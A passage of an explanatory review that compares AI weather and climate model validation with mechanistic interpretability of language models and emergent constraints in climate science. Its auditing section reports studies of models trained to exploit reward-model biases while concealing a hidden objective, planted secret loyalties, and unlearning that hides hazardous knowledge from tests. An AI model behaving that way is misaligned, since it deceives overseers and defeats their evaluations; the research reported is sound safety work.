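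In *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (2019), Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues derive the general version of this equation and test it on networks trained on a full year of simulation. The average error of the network with the laws built in was within 3% of the unconstrained network's. It was more accurate on the combined heating and moisture term in the energy law, but not on that term's individual components or on rainfall. The outputs it calculated from the laws had systematically larger errors than its other outputs, though giving them more weight in training could correct this.

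O'Loughlin and colleagues still prefer the built-in design, because scientists know which layer makes it conserve energy. They compare the penalised network to a climate model whose output is corrected afterwards. That seems a little unfair, since the penalty changes what the network learns during training. The built-in design gives a stronger guarantee, but only about conservation. Someone who mainly wanted accurate output in the warmer climate would have done better with the lightly penalised network.

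*Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models* (2018) describes a network that approximately conserved energy over five simulated years, although nothing constrained it to do so. The free network's violations in the warmer climate are a reason not to assume that such learned conservation will hold when conditions change.

### A flat map of a round planet

Researchers have also traced a network's failure to one part of its design. Some AI weather models use a Fourier transform, which breaks a global map into waves. The network adjusts the waves and turns them back into a map. Each repetition advances the forecast by six hours, using the previous output as its input. The usual Fourier transform treats the map as a flat rectangle whose opposite edges join. This correctly joins the east and west edges, but it also joins the North Pole to the South Pole.

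*Spherical Fourier Neural Operators* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2023) replaced the flat waves with spherical harmonics, the equivalent wave patterns on a sphere. The flat version stayed stable for about 25 simulated days, or 100 steps, and the spherical version for a year, or 1,460 steps. Errors in the flat version grew towards the poles, where a fault in the geometry should show up, so the diagnosis is more convincing than it would be from the longer run alone.

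An ordinary forecasting test would not have revealed the fault. On a standard five-day score for large-scale weather patterns, where 1 is perfect, the better flat network reached 0.868 and the better spherical one 0.873. The difference became obvious only when the researchers fed each network's output back into it hundreds of times.

According to *A library for differentiable signal processing and machine learning on the sphere* (2026), several later weather and climate models use the spherical design, including the ACE models from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The ACE models later failed in warmer climates for a different reason.

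### Withholding the strongest cyclones

A developer usually can't tell whether a network handled an extreme event by extrapolating or by drawing on similar events in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, settled this for one model, FourCastNet, by controlling its training data. They removed every sample from the 1979–2015 weather record that had an air pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. This took out a quarter of the data, including nearly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones, because stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres.

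A control version left out the same amount of data but kept the strong cyclones. Another version left out only the strong cyclones in the western Pacific, and another only those in the North Atlantic. The researchers trained five networks, each with different random starting weights, on each of the five training sets, including the full data. They tested all 25 networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018–2023, which they defined as storms below 970 hectopascals.

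The networks trained without strong cyclones predicted pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a cyclone already stronger than any in the training data, they predicted that it would weaken. The control networks did about as well as those trained on the full data, so the smaller training set did not cause these errors. A few forecasts from the networks trained without strong cyclones reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulations were becoming unstable and about to break down.

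The networks trained without strong cyclones scored about as well as the others on global weather and weaker cyclones. A developer who looked only at those scores would not have noticed a problem. The faulty forecasts also didn't look wrong, because they showed a plausible, moderate storm.

Networks trained without the strong cyclones of one basin did much better, predicting pressures well below 970 for many storms there. They had apparently learned from similar cyclones in other oceans. The training data also contained plenty of storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these were no substitute. They draw their energy from a different process, and their winds relate differently to pressure. Whether an event is new to a network therefore depends on its physical mechanism as well as on how extreme it is.

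Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts kept a physical balance between wind and pressure that holds in real cyclones. Within about 200 km of the centre, the balance failed both for networks trained on the full data and for those trained without strong cyclones. This process check found a real fault, but it did not distinguish the networks that could forecast Category 5 cyclones from those that couldn't. Sun and colleagues doubt that enforcing the balance would have made up for the lack of strong cyclones in the training data.

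Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to share the weakness, but they tested only one, which is now old. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluates three newer models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use outperformed the leading physics-based ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than globally. This doesn't show whether the newer models share the weakness, because their training data still included strong cyclones.

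### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Retraining a model many times takes a lot of computing, so other researchers have looked for naturally occurring events that go beyond the training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, took the highest and lowest values for each place and calendar month in 1979–2017 and looked for later values that broke those records. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in the data for 2020, counting each grid point and time separately.

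Across all weather conditions, AI models mostly outperformed HRES, the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. For record-breaking weather, however, HRES outperformed GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi at almost every forecast length. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the previous record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

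Three papers from October 2026 dispute that conclusion. GraphCast and competing models issue a single forecast close to the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40 °C, and on 100 similar days a model correctly forecasts an average of 38 °C. On the few days when the temperature exceeds 40 °C, the forecast will be more than 2 °C too low, and the error will grow with the margin by which the record is broken. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that even an ideal forecast of the average would show this pattern. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection by also selecting events in which the forecast, rather than the observation, exceeded the record, and HRES still performed better.

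Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four newer AI systems that produce many possible forecasts instead of one, and compared their forecasts for 2022 with those of the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. Their score covers every case, so it penalises false alarms as well as missed records. For heat two days ahead, the AI systems scored 18 to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble when the threshold was the old record, and 55 to 62% better when it was two local standard deviations beyond the record. Results for wind were mixed, and one small AI system scored 29% worse than the physics-based ensemble at the old record.

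The larger heat figures need some care because only 28 observations passed the higher threshold, and the physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. Much of the AI systems' advantage came from avoiding false alarms, which is useful but different from predicting the records that were broken. When the researchers re-examined the older models for 2020, the temperature rankings could reverse depending on which reconstruction of the weather they treated as the truth.

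*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reduces that last worry for heat, because weather-station measurements confirmed the AI models' advantage. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that physics-based and AI models contain similar information about extremes, and that rankings differ mainly because different scores penalise different kinds of miscalibration.

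The newer results make it implausible that neural networks are generally unable to forecast records, at least for heat. They are weaker evidence that the networks can extrapolate, because a record in one place may be ordinary weather elsewhere. A network trained on the whole globe may have seen many similar days, just as the cyclone networks could learn from storms in another ocean.

### Warmer seas and more carbon dioxide

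A warmer climate is a harder test, because the whole planet changes at once. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) ran eight AI models through the same experiments, in a format modelled on CMIP. Each model was trained on weather from 1979–2014 and then simulated 1979–2024 using observed sea temperatures. The models reproduced the historical climate about as well as a conventional model did, although some underestimated the warming trend. When the organisers raised sea temperatures everywhere by 2 and 4 °C, the models' predictions diverged. No observations exist for such a world, so these predictions can only be compared with those of physics-based models.

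The organisers did not allow carbon dioxide as an input. It rose steadily throughout the training period, so a network could infer the date from it and learn when particular events happened, such as a major El Niño (a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific). This would help the network reproduce the past but not predict the future.

One of the models in the comparison, NeuralGCM, solves the equations of air motion conventionally and uses a neural network for the remaining processes. In *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) ran three 36-year simulations at each of two levels of ocean warming, 2 and 4 °C, and compared the results with seven CMIP6 models. They also did 20 one-year runs at each degree of warming from 1 to 4 °C. NeuralGCM's global average temperature and rainfall and the main wind patterns of its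 lower atmosphere responded much as they did in the physics-based models. Its high-altitude warming and stratospheric winds differed from theirs. The physical core probably helps, but it does not ensure a realistic response everywhere.

One version of the ACE model, trained on simulations with one, two and four times today's carbon dioxide, could also simulate the climate at three times, a level it had not been trained on. But when researchers quadrupled carbon dioxide abruptly, the simulated atmosphere jumped almost at once to its fully warmed state, before the ocean had time to warm, and energy was not conserved. In another version, the land cooled when researchers warmed the sea.

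Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, traced both failures to the training data. Warm seas and high carbon dioxide always occurred together in that data, so the networks could not learn the effect of each separately. The test at three times today's carbon dioxide also combined the two, so it could not reveal the problem.

To separate the effects of carbon dioxide and sea temperature, the researchers ran nine five-year simulations with a physics-based model. Sea temperatures rose by 1 °C a year, while carbon dioxide jumped every 30 days to a random level between a quarter and four times a central value. They then trained eight networks, with or without the new data and with or without a built-in rule that conserves the atmosphere's total energy, making two networks for each combination. The new data was necessary to separate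 the two effects, even with the energy rule. The model with both the new data and the rule accurately handled the abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide and the warmer seas, and it needed about 25% fewer training samples than either predecessor.

"Accurately" here means that it matched the physics-based model that supplied its training data, including that model's errors. Still, the experiment illustrates well the main benefit that O'Loughlin (2026), in *Earning Credibility in AI-Driven Climate Science*, sees in component-level understanding. Scientists who know a model's parts can change one and test whether a fault persists.

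### What a built-in constraint guarantees

Unlike testing, building a constraint into a network's architecture guarantees that it holds for every input, including inputs nobody thought to test. Beucler's network with the built-in constraint conserved energy as reliably in the warmer climate as in the one it was trained on, because the last step of the calculation enforces conservation. A developer can rule out that kind of error, provided the law is right and the code implements it correctly.

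A constraint guarantees only the property it enforces. Conservation of energy does not determine how much heat goes to each layer of air, and the energy rule in Clark's model adds the same temperature correction everywhere on the globe. Spherical geometry removed the errors at the poles, but it did not enable the ACE models to separate the effect of carbon dioxide from that of a warm sea. To achieve that, researchers had to suspect that these two inputs were entangled and create data in which they varied separately.

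Language models have no equivalent of energy conservation for most of their important behaviour, but developers can build hard limits into the software around them. A coding assistant running on a computer with no outside connection cannot send a customer's password over the internet, whatever anyone types. A safety case can rely on that limit without knowledge of the model's internals, but it would need other evidence that the assistant won't copy the password into a file that a colleague later publishes.

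## What experiments on the internals of language models show

Researchers can read every number inside a language model, change some of them and rerun the model on the same text, much as climate modellers swap one cloud scheme for another. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. So far, researchers have found convincing explanations for particular behaviours, but not for most of what large models do.

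A language model converts each word or word fragment into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block moves information between positions in the text. A second block, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), then processes each position separately, using thousands of neurons. Each neuron calculates one number, its activation, and adds a fixed pattern, multiplied by its activation, to the list at that position.

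Researchers look inside the network for *features*, patterns of activity that stand for a concept, and for *circuits*, connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Single neurons long seemed poor candidates for features because many responded to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. Researchers therefore trained additional networks to separate the concepts, and built most of their tools on the result.

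### From a feature to a tested claim

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, named the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. They tested this in four steps:

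1. **Find the parts.** They trained a replacement for the model's MLP neurons, made of 30 million features, and traced which features influenced which on this prompt. Features for Dallas strengthened features for Texas. These combined with features for "capital" to push the model towards "Austin".
2. **Predict.** If this account is right, suppressing the Dallas features should weaken the Texas features but leave alone the features that push the model to name a capital.
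3. **Intervene.** They suppressed each group of features in the original model, since a result in the replacement would say little about Claude.
4. **Compare.** The main effects matched the predictions. With the Dallas features suppressed, the model named other state capitals. With the "name a capital" features suppressed, it gave words that were not capitals.

The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Gleckler produced the same kind of evidence by replacing simulated clouds with observed ones.

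The team had labelled the features before measuring any effects, which made it harder to fit an explanation to the results. Some of the agreement was automatic, because the method holds the early layers at their altered values and so guarantees certain predicted effects inside those layers. Lindsey and colleagues therefore relied most on changes in the model's final output. They also found that a shortcut from Dallas to Austin contributed to the answer alongside the two-step reasoning.

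The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they published a selection of the successes. They say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The diagrams include "error nodes", which represent the difference between the replacement model's activity and the original's, and nobody can interpret them. The researchers also copied the attention patterns from the original model, so the diagrams don't show why the model attended to one word rather than another.

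Failure to find a mechanism is hard to interpret. In about half of the rhyming couplets investigated, the team found features for the rhyming word already active before Claude began the second line, and changing them changed how the line ended. In the others, Claude may not have planned ahead, or the replacement model may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

### Necessity, sufficiency and faithfulness

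A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if disabling it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour with everything else disabled. "Disabling" usually means overwriting a part's activations with reference values, such as those from a different prompt. Barez and colleagues express both properties as fractions of the intact model's average score on the behaviour:

necessity = 1 − (average score with the circuit disabled) / (average score intact)

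sufficiency = (average score with everything else disabled) / (average score intact)

A circuit can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary. Suppose a network contains two circuits, either of which can make it refuse a harmful request. Disabling just one changes nothing, so its necessity is 0. Disabling only the other also preserves every refusal, so the first circuit's sufficiency is 1. A researcher who measured only necessity would conclude that neither circuit mattered. The swaps of CESM2's cloud schemes had a similar complication.

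Researchers often call a circuit faithful if it is necessary and sufficient. More broadly, faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) follows Jacovi and Goldberg in separating faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. Some explanation methods give the same output after researchers replace the network's weights with random numbers, so their explanations can't reflect anything the network learned, even if they look plausible.

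A circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits typically explain 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, and parts outside the circuit may handle unusual cases. A larger circuit might cover more of these cases, but people may be unable to follow it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that an explanation has to carry over to new examples, since a circuit can work on one slice of a benchmark and fail elsewhere.

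### Five ways to evaluate an explanation

Researchers have mostly evaluated each method by its own criteria, which makes results hard to compare. Barez and colleagues propose evaluating every method on the same five dimensions.

| Dimension | What it asks | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do a method's importance scores match the effects of real interventions? | Correlation between a part's score and the change when researchers overwrite it |
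| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | Share of inputs on which overwriting those parts has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that should not matter? | Agreement between repeated training runs, or between paraphrases of a prompt |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Effect on the target behaviour as a share of the effects on all behaviours tested |
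| Human interpretability | Can people use the explanation? | Improvement in people's predictions of the model's behaviour on new inputs |

One proposal is to compare each result with the effect of disabling randomly chosen parts of the same size, because damaging any large part of a network may degrade a behaviour. It also calls for researchers to report failures, since papers often present selected examples where a method worked well. Its proponents acknowledge that the pass marks lack a theoretical basis and that a full evaluation may require too many resources for large studies.

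A safety case could rely on some of the dimensions more than others. A developer repairing a known fault mainly needs causal validity, including specificity, so that the repair doesn't damage other behaviours. The developer needs completeness to argue that a model will never behave in a certain way, because an unexamined part of the model might produce that behaviour.

### Why a 95% average leaves the other inputs open

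Suppose a developer wants to explain why a model refuses harmful requests. The developer scores each response so that a positive score means it leans towards refusal and a negative score means it leans towards compliance. The intact model scores 10 on each of 10,000 test requests. The table shows three hypothetical circuits, each tested with the rest of the model disabled.

| Circuit | Score on most requests | Score on the rest | Average | Sufficiency |
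|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.5 on all 10,000 | – | 9.5 | 95% |
| B | 10 on 9,500 | 0 on 500 | 9.5 | 95% |
| C | 10 on 9,800 | −15 on 200 | 9.5 | 95% |

A published figure of 95% would not distinguish circuits A, B and C. Circuit A accounts for almost all of each refusal. Circuit B contributes nothing on 500 requests, and circuit C by itself would comply with 200. The intact model refuses those 200, so something outside circuit C must be overriding it. The developer doesn't know what that is, or whether a longer conversation or another round of training would switch it off.

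Researchers can limit the score for each input to between 0 and 1, which rules out circuit C's negative values. With that limit, a circuit that averages 95% can score zero on at most 5% of test inputs. But the average doesn't restrict which inputs those are or what the model does on them. For the public service with ten million requests a day, 5% is 500,000 requests for which the circuit may explain nothing, even if most of the answers are safe.

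Even that limit holds only for requests like those in the test. If one request in a million contains a phrase that activates a different mechanism, a sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including one, but the public service would receive about ten such requests a day. Examining the inputs that a circuit fails to explain, as Barez and colleagues recommend, would expose the problem with circuits B and C but not a trigger missing from the sample. Some researchers hope to cover such triggers with proofs that use a network's mechanisms to bound its behaviour on all inputs.

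### What sparse autoencoders leave out

The additional networks that researchers train to separate concepts are often sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder takes a list of activations x from the model, converts it into a much longer list of features f, and rebuilds an approximation x̂ from them:

f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Df + c

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. In a common version, training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ∑f. The first term measures reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity so that only a few features are active at a time. People can then label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. A larger λ tends to make the features look cleaner, but it may discard information the model uses.

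The remainder, x − x̂, is substantial. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton and colleagues, 2024) reports that autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance in one layer's activations unexplained. Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they substituted its output for the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. The missing part therefore contains much of what distinguishes a strong model from a weaker one, which is a problem for using the features to assess dangerous abilities.

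Autoencoders also find different features when retrained. Paulo and Belrose trained several on the same data from the same language model, changing only the random starting weights, and matched up their features. In one case with 131,000 features, only about 30% were shared across runs, so a developer can't treat the features from one run as a complete inventory of what the model represents. Researchers also can't tell from the overlap alone which features are real, partly because two runs may divide the same concept in different ways.

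The usual summary scores for autoencoders don't show whether the features reflect anything the model learned. Autoencoders can produce features that seem interpretable even from a network with random weights, because some structure in the text survives the random calculation. Researchers therefore need to compare the features with those from an untrained network, as well as give convincing examples.

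In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team used autoencoders to try to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations, did this almost perfectly. Classifiers that used autoencoder features did worse, and the team gave autoencoder research a lower priority afterwards. The result is strong evidence against using autoencoders to detect something that a developer can already describe and has examples of. It is weaker evidence against using them to search for problems that nobody has thought of, because a probe needs labelled examples.

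The common assumption that each direction in a network's activations stands for one concept can fail. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector (a pattern added to the activations to change a model's behaviour) that steered the model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards their own task but, added together, steered towards an unrelated one. Hewitt designed these vectors to behave unusually, so they don't show how often ordinary features behave this way, but they do show that an intervention tested at one strength may have a quite different effect at another.

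### Single neurons turn out to be easier to read

In late 2026 several groups challenged the reason for using autoencoders. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition, which Cammarata had helped to produce. The essay treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function and about 7% have two related functions. Another 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had classed only about 1.7% of neurons in an earlier model as interpretable.

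The numbers depend on what counts as "one job" and on how many weak activations a researcher includes. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the *Titanic* that also responds, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines. The essay describes such neurons as having grown outwards from one concept into neighbouring ones. That may reassure someone who wants to know what a neuron mainly responds to, but finding everything it responds to still requires examining the weak activations.

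More systematic experiments on another Qwen model support part of the argument. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert blocks (groups of neurons that it uses selectively), and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a more demanding test than asking whether a description sounds right, the researchers disabled a neuron and substituted activity simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair, at least where the neuron was strongly active.

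Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in a Llama model was active for both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but both times it added the name "John". They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

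In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already reported that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and used them to trace circuits. Neurons are also more practical because they are part of the model itself, so researchers don't need an imperfect replacement. Superposition may still occur elsewhere in the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that the shared list of numbers running through the layers needs compression much more than the neurons do.

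Larger models also give a person more neurons to read when following one step of the computation, even if each neuron is clear. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed active for each word or word fragment to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold because the largest model has so many more neurons in total.

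Critics also dispute how much these findings show. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing coverage by *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings.

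Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% do not necessarily conflict, because they may measure different things. A person might know what almost every subroutine in a climate model is for and still be unable to explain why the model produces a particular storm. Most of the neuron results concern what individual parts do, but a safety case also requires knowing how they combine. Many parts also remain unexplained. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons, and so about 3.3 million poles, and the unexplained 2 to 4% amounts to roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

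### Searching for planted flaws

Blind auditing tests measure whether these tools help people find a problem they don't know about. One group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another group tries to find it. Because the first group knows what the flaw is, it can count successes and failures.

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran such a test at Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They invented biases for reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training. One was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained a model to exploit these supposed biases, and it learned to do so while concealing it. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what its hidden objective was.

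Three teams found the objective. They had access to the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and prompts meant to provoke the behaviour. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not find it. This suggests that access to internals helps, but there were only four teams, and the fourth lacked both the weights and the training data. A successful team might have learned most from the training data, which would have contained documents about the invented biases.

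Automated auditors have since allowed researchers to repeat such tests many times. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI agent found the root cause of a planted problem in 13% of its investigations. The rate rose to 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many parallel investigations. *AuditBench* (2026) extended the approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties. Tools that examine a model's internals sometimes helped, but the auditing agent did best with tools that generated varied prompts and examined the answers. Some tools produced useful evidence when researchers tested them alone but did not improve the agent's success rate, apparently because the agent did not use the evidence well.

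More recent work on neurons suggests that internal evidence may help most in finding behaviours and knowledge that tests can miss. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of models before and after further training, and the differences helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had planted. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. These models scored worse on tests of that knowledge, but most of the methods appeared to hide it rather than remove it, so a developer who relied on the scores would have wrongly concluded that it was gone.

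Success at finding planted flaws may not carry over to natural ones. Researchers usually plant a flaw with brief additional training, which may leave clearer traces than a tendency that developed gradually alongside the model's abilities. The auditors also know that there is something to find, whereas with a real model they have to decide when to stop looking without knowing whether there is a flaw.

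An audit that finds nothing is therefore modest evidence of safety. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw, and an audit catches such flaws 42% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to (0.10 × 0.58) / (0.10 × 0.58 + 0.90), or about 6%. If the audit catches such flaws only 13% of the time, the chance falls only to about 9%. Both calculations assume that natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones.

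### Partial or complete understanding

Researchers disagree about what interpretability research should aim for, given results like these. Nanda argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that the field is unlikely to produce a highly reliable way to tell whether an advanced model is deceiving people, because current tools leave errors of unknown importance and it is hard to prove that something is absent from a network. Nanda still considers interpretability worthwhile as one safeguard among several, because it can catch problems that behavioural tests miss. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a later piece from Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, recommends judging methods by whether they help with concrete safety-relevant tasks, and using simpler methods where those work equally well.

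Others think that researchers should still try to understand networks completely. Leo Gao of OpenAI argues for this in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), citing progress in finding circuits that are both simple and faithful. Gao and colleagues trained small language models in which almost all the weights were zero. For some simple tasks, they could isolate circuits small enough for a person to follow and check that these were necessary and sufficient. Such networks take much more compute to train to the same ability, so researchers cannot yet use the method to explain the models that companies sell.

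The two sides disagree more about what a safety argument will need than about the evidence. An incomplete account can establish that a mechanism exists. Lindsey and colleagues showed that a Texas feature affected Claude's answer without having to understand the rest of the model, and an auditor who finds a hidden objective can act on it without explaining anything else. That may well be enough for monitoring and repair. Showing that a model contains *no* mechanism for deception is much harder, since the mechanism could be in the part that nobody has explained.

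That is a real argument for seeking a complete explanation, but it doesn't show that developers can get one in time to use it. A developer has to decide whether to release a particular model, and a full explanation that arrives after the model has been replaced won't help. The pragmatic approach has the better record on present-day tasks, but its supporters can claim only that their tools found no sign of deception, with a measured chance of having missed it.

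## Emergent constraints in climate science and how they have fared

Explaining one model from the inside is slow, in climate science as in AI. But climate scientists also have dozens of models of the same planet, and they can look for patterns across them. If the models that warm most in the future also share a feature that is measurable today, scientists can measure that feature on the real Earth and judge which projections are more believable. They call such a relationship an emergent constraint because it emerges only across the ensemble of models.

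Emergent constraints appeal to people who only partly understand a model, because they relate future changes, which can't be observed yet, to something that can be measured today. Researchers have published dozens of them and tested many on newer models. Most of those tests gave poor results, for reasons that are fairly well understood.

### From a line of best fit to a prediction

Let x be something that scientists can observe and y a future quantity, such as climate sensitivity (ECS). Each of M models supplies one value of x and one of y, and a straight line through the points gives

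ŷ = a + bx

Scientists then insert the value of x measured on the real Earth, x₀. Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, set out the usual way to carry the errors through. The models scatter around the line with variance

s² = Σ(yₘ − ŷₘ)² / (M − 2)

and the variance of a prediction at x is

σ²(x) = s² [1 + 1/M + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xₘ − x̄)²]

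where x̄ is the models' average value of x. Inside the brackets, the 1 allows for the scatter of individual models and 1/M for uncertainty about the height of the line. The last term allows for uncertainty about its slope, which matters more when the real Earth is far from the average model.

The measurement of x has its own error, with standard deviation σₓ. Schlund and colleagues average the prediction over every value of x that the measurement allows, weighted by how probable each value is:

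P(y | x₀) = ∫ P(y | x) P(x | x₀) dx

If the errors follow bell curves, the total variance is close to σ²(x₀) + b²σₓ².

In an invented ensemble of 16 models, climate sensitivity y averages 3.2 °C with a standard deviation of 0.77 °C. The observable x has mean x̄ = 10 and Σ(xₘ − x̄)² = 60. The regression line has slope b = 0.3 and residual standard deviation s = 0.5, so the correlation r between x and y is about 0.78. If the measured value of x is 9 ± 1, the best estimate of sensitivity is 3.2 − 0.3 = 2.9 °C. The regression contributes a variance of 0.25 × (1 + 0.06 + 0.02) = 0.27 and the measurement adds 0.09, so the standard deviation is √0.36 = 0.6 °C. That is only about a fifth smaller than the original 0.77 °C, even though the correlation looks impressive on a graph.

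Even a perfect measurement would leave roughly √(1 − r²) of the models' original spread, which is 63% at r = 0.78 and 95% at r = 0.3.

Even this calculation leaves something out. Two runs of the same model differ by chance, because weather is chaotic, and the real Earth provides only one run. Simpson, McKinnon and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Constraints on the Large-Scale Atmospheric Circulation and Regional Hydroclimate*, therefore write the real future change as

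Δy = a + bx + ε + δ

where ε is chance variability and δ is any part of the response that the constraint doesn't describe. They estimate the size of δ from the scatter of the models around the line. In doing so, they assume that the real Earth departs from the line about as much as a typical model does. Nobody can check that assumption by studying the models alone.

### Snow that melts every spring

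One of the earliest emergent constraints is still one of the best. Snow reflects sunlight, and when it melts, the darker ground absorbs more heat and causes further melting. Hall and Qu (2006), in *Using the current seasonal cycle to constrain snow albedo feedback*, found that 17 climate models disagreed by a factor of three about the strength of this feedback. ("Albedo" means reflectivity.) They split the feedback into two factors:

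change in absorbed sunlight per degree = −I × (Δαₚ/Δαₛ) × (Δαₛ/ΔT)

Here I is the incoming sunlight, αₛ the reflectivity of the ground, αₚ the reflectivity of the planet seen from space, and T the air temperature near the ground. Most models agreed to within 10% on the first ratio, which depends on how the atmosphere weakens the effect of a change in the ground's reflectivity. Nearly all the disagreement was in the second ratio, the ground's loss of reflectivity per degree of warming.

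The same loss of reflectivity happens every spring. For each model, Hall and Qu divided the change in reflectivity over northern land from April to May by the change in temperature, then compared the result with the same ratio for warming between the twentieth and twenty-second centuries. The seasonal ratio accounted for 92% of the variance in the long-term one. The slope of the line was close to one, so each model lost about as much reflectivity per degree in spring as it did over the long term.

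Hall and Qu then compared the models with nearly 20 years of satellite data. The feedback was very close to the observed range in three models, too weak in eleven and too strong in three. The satellites had measured reflectivity at only one visible wavelength, and converting this to all wavelengths added an error that Hall and Qu could not quantify. But the models with the weakest feedback could be right only if the satellite data overstated the loss of reflectivity from April to May by a factor of two.

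In *Assessing Prior Emergent Constraints on Surface Albedo Feedback in CMIP6*, Thackeray, Hall and colleagues (2021) tested the snow relationship on CMIP6 models, which had played no part in the original finding. They report that it was as strong as in earlier generations of models, and that a similar relationship for sea ice was slightly weaker.

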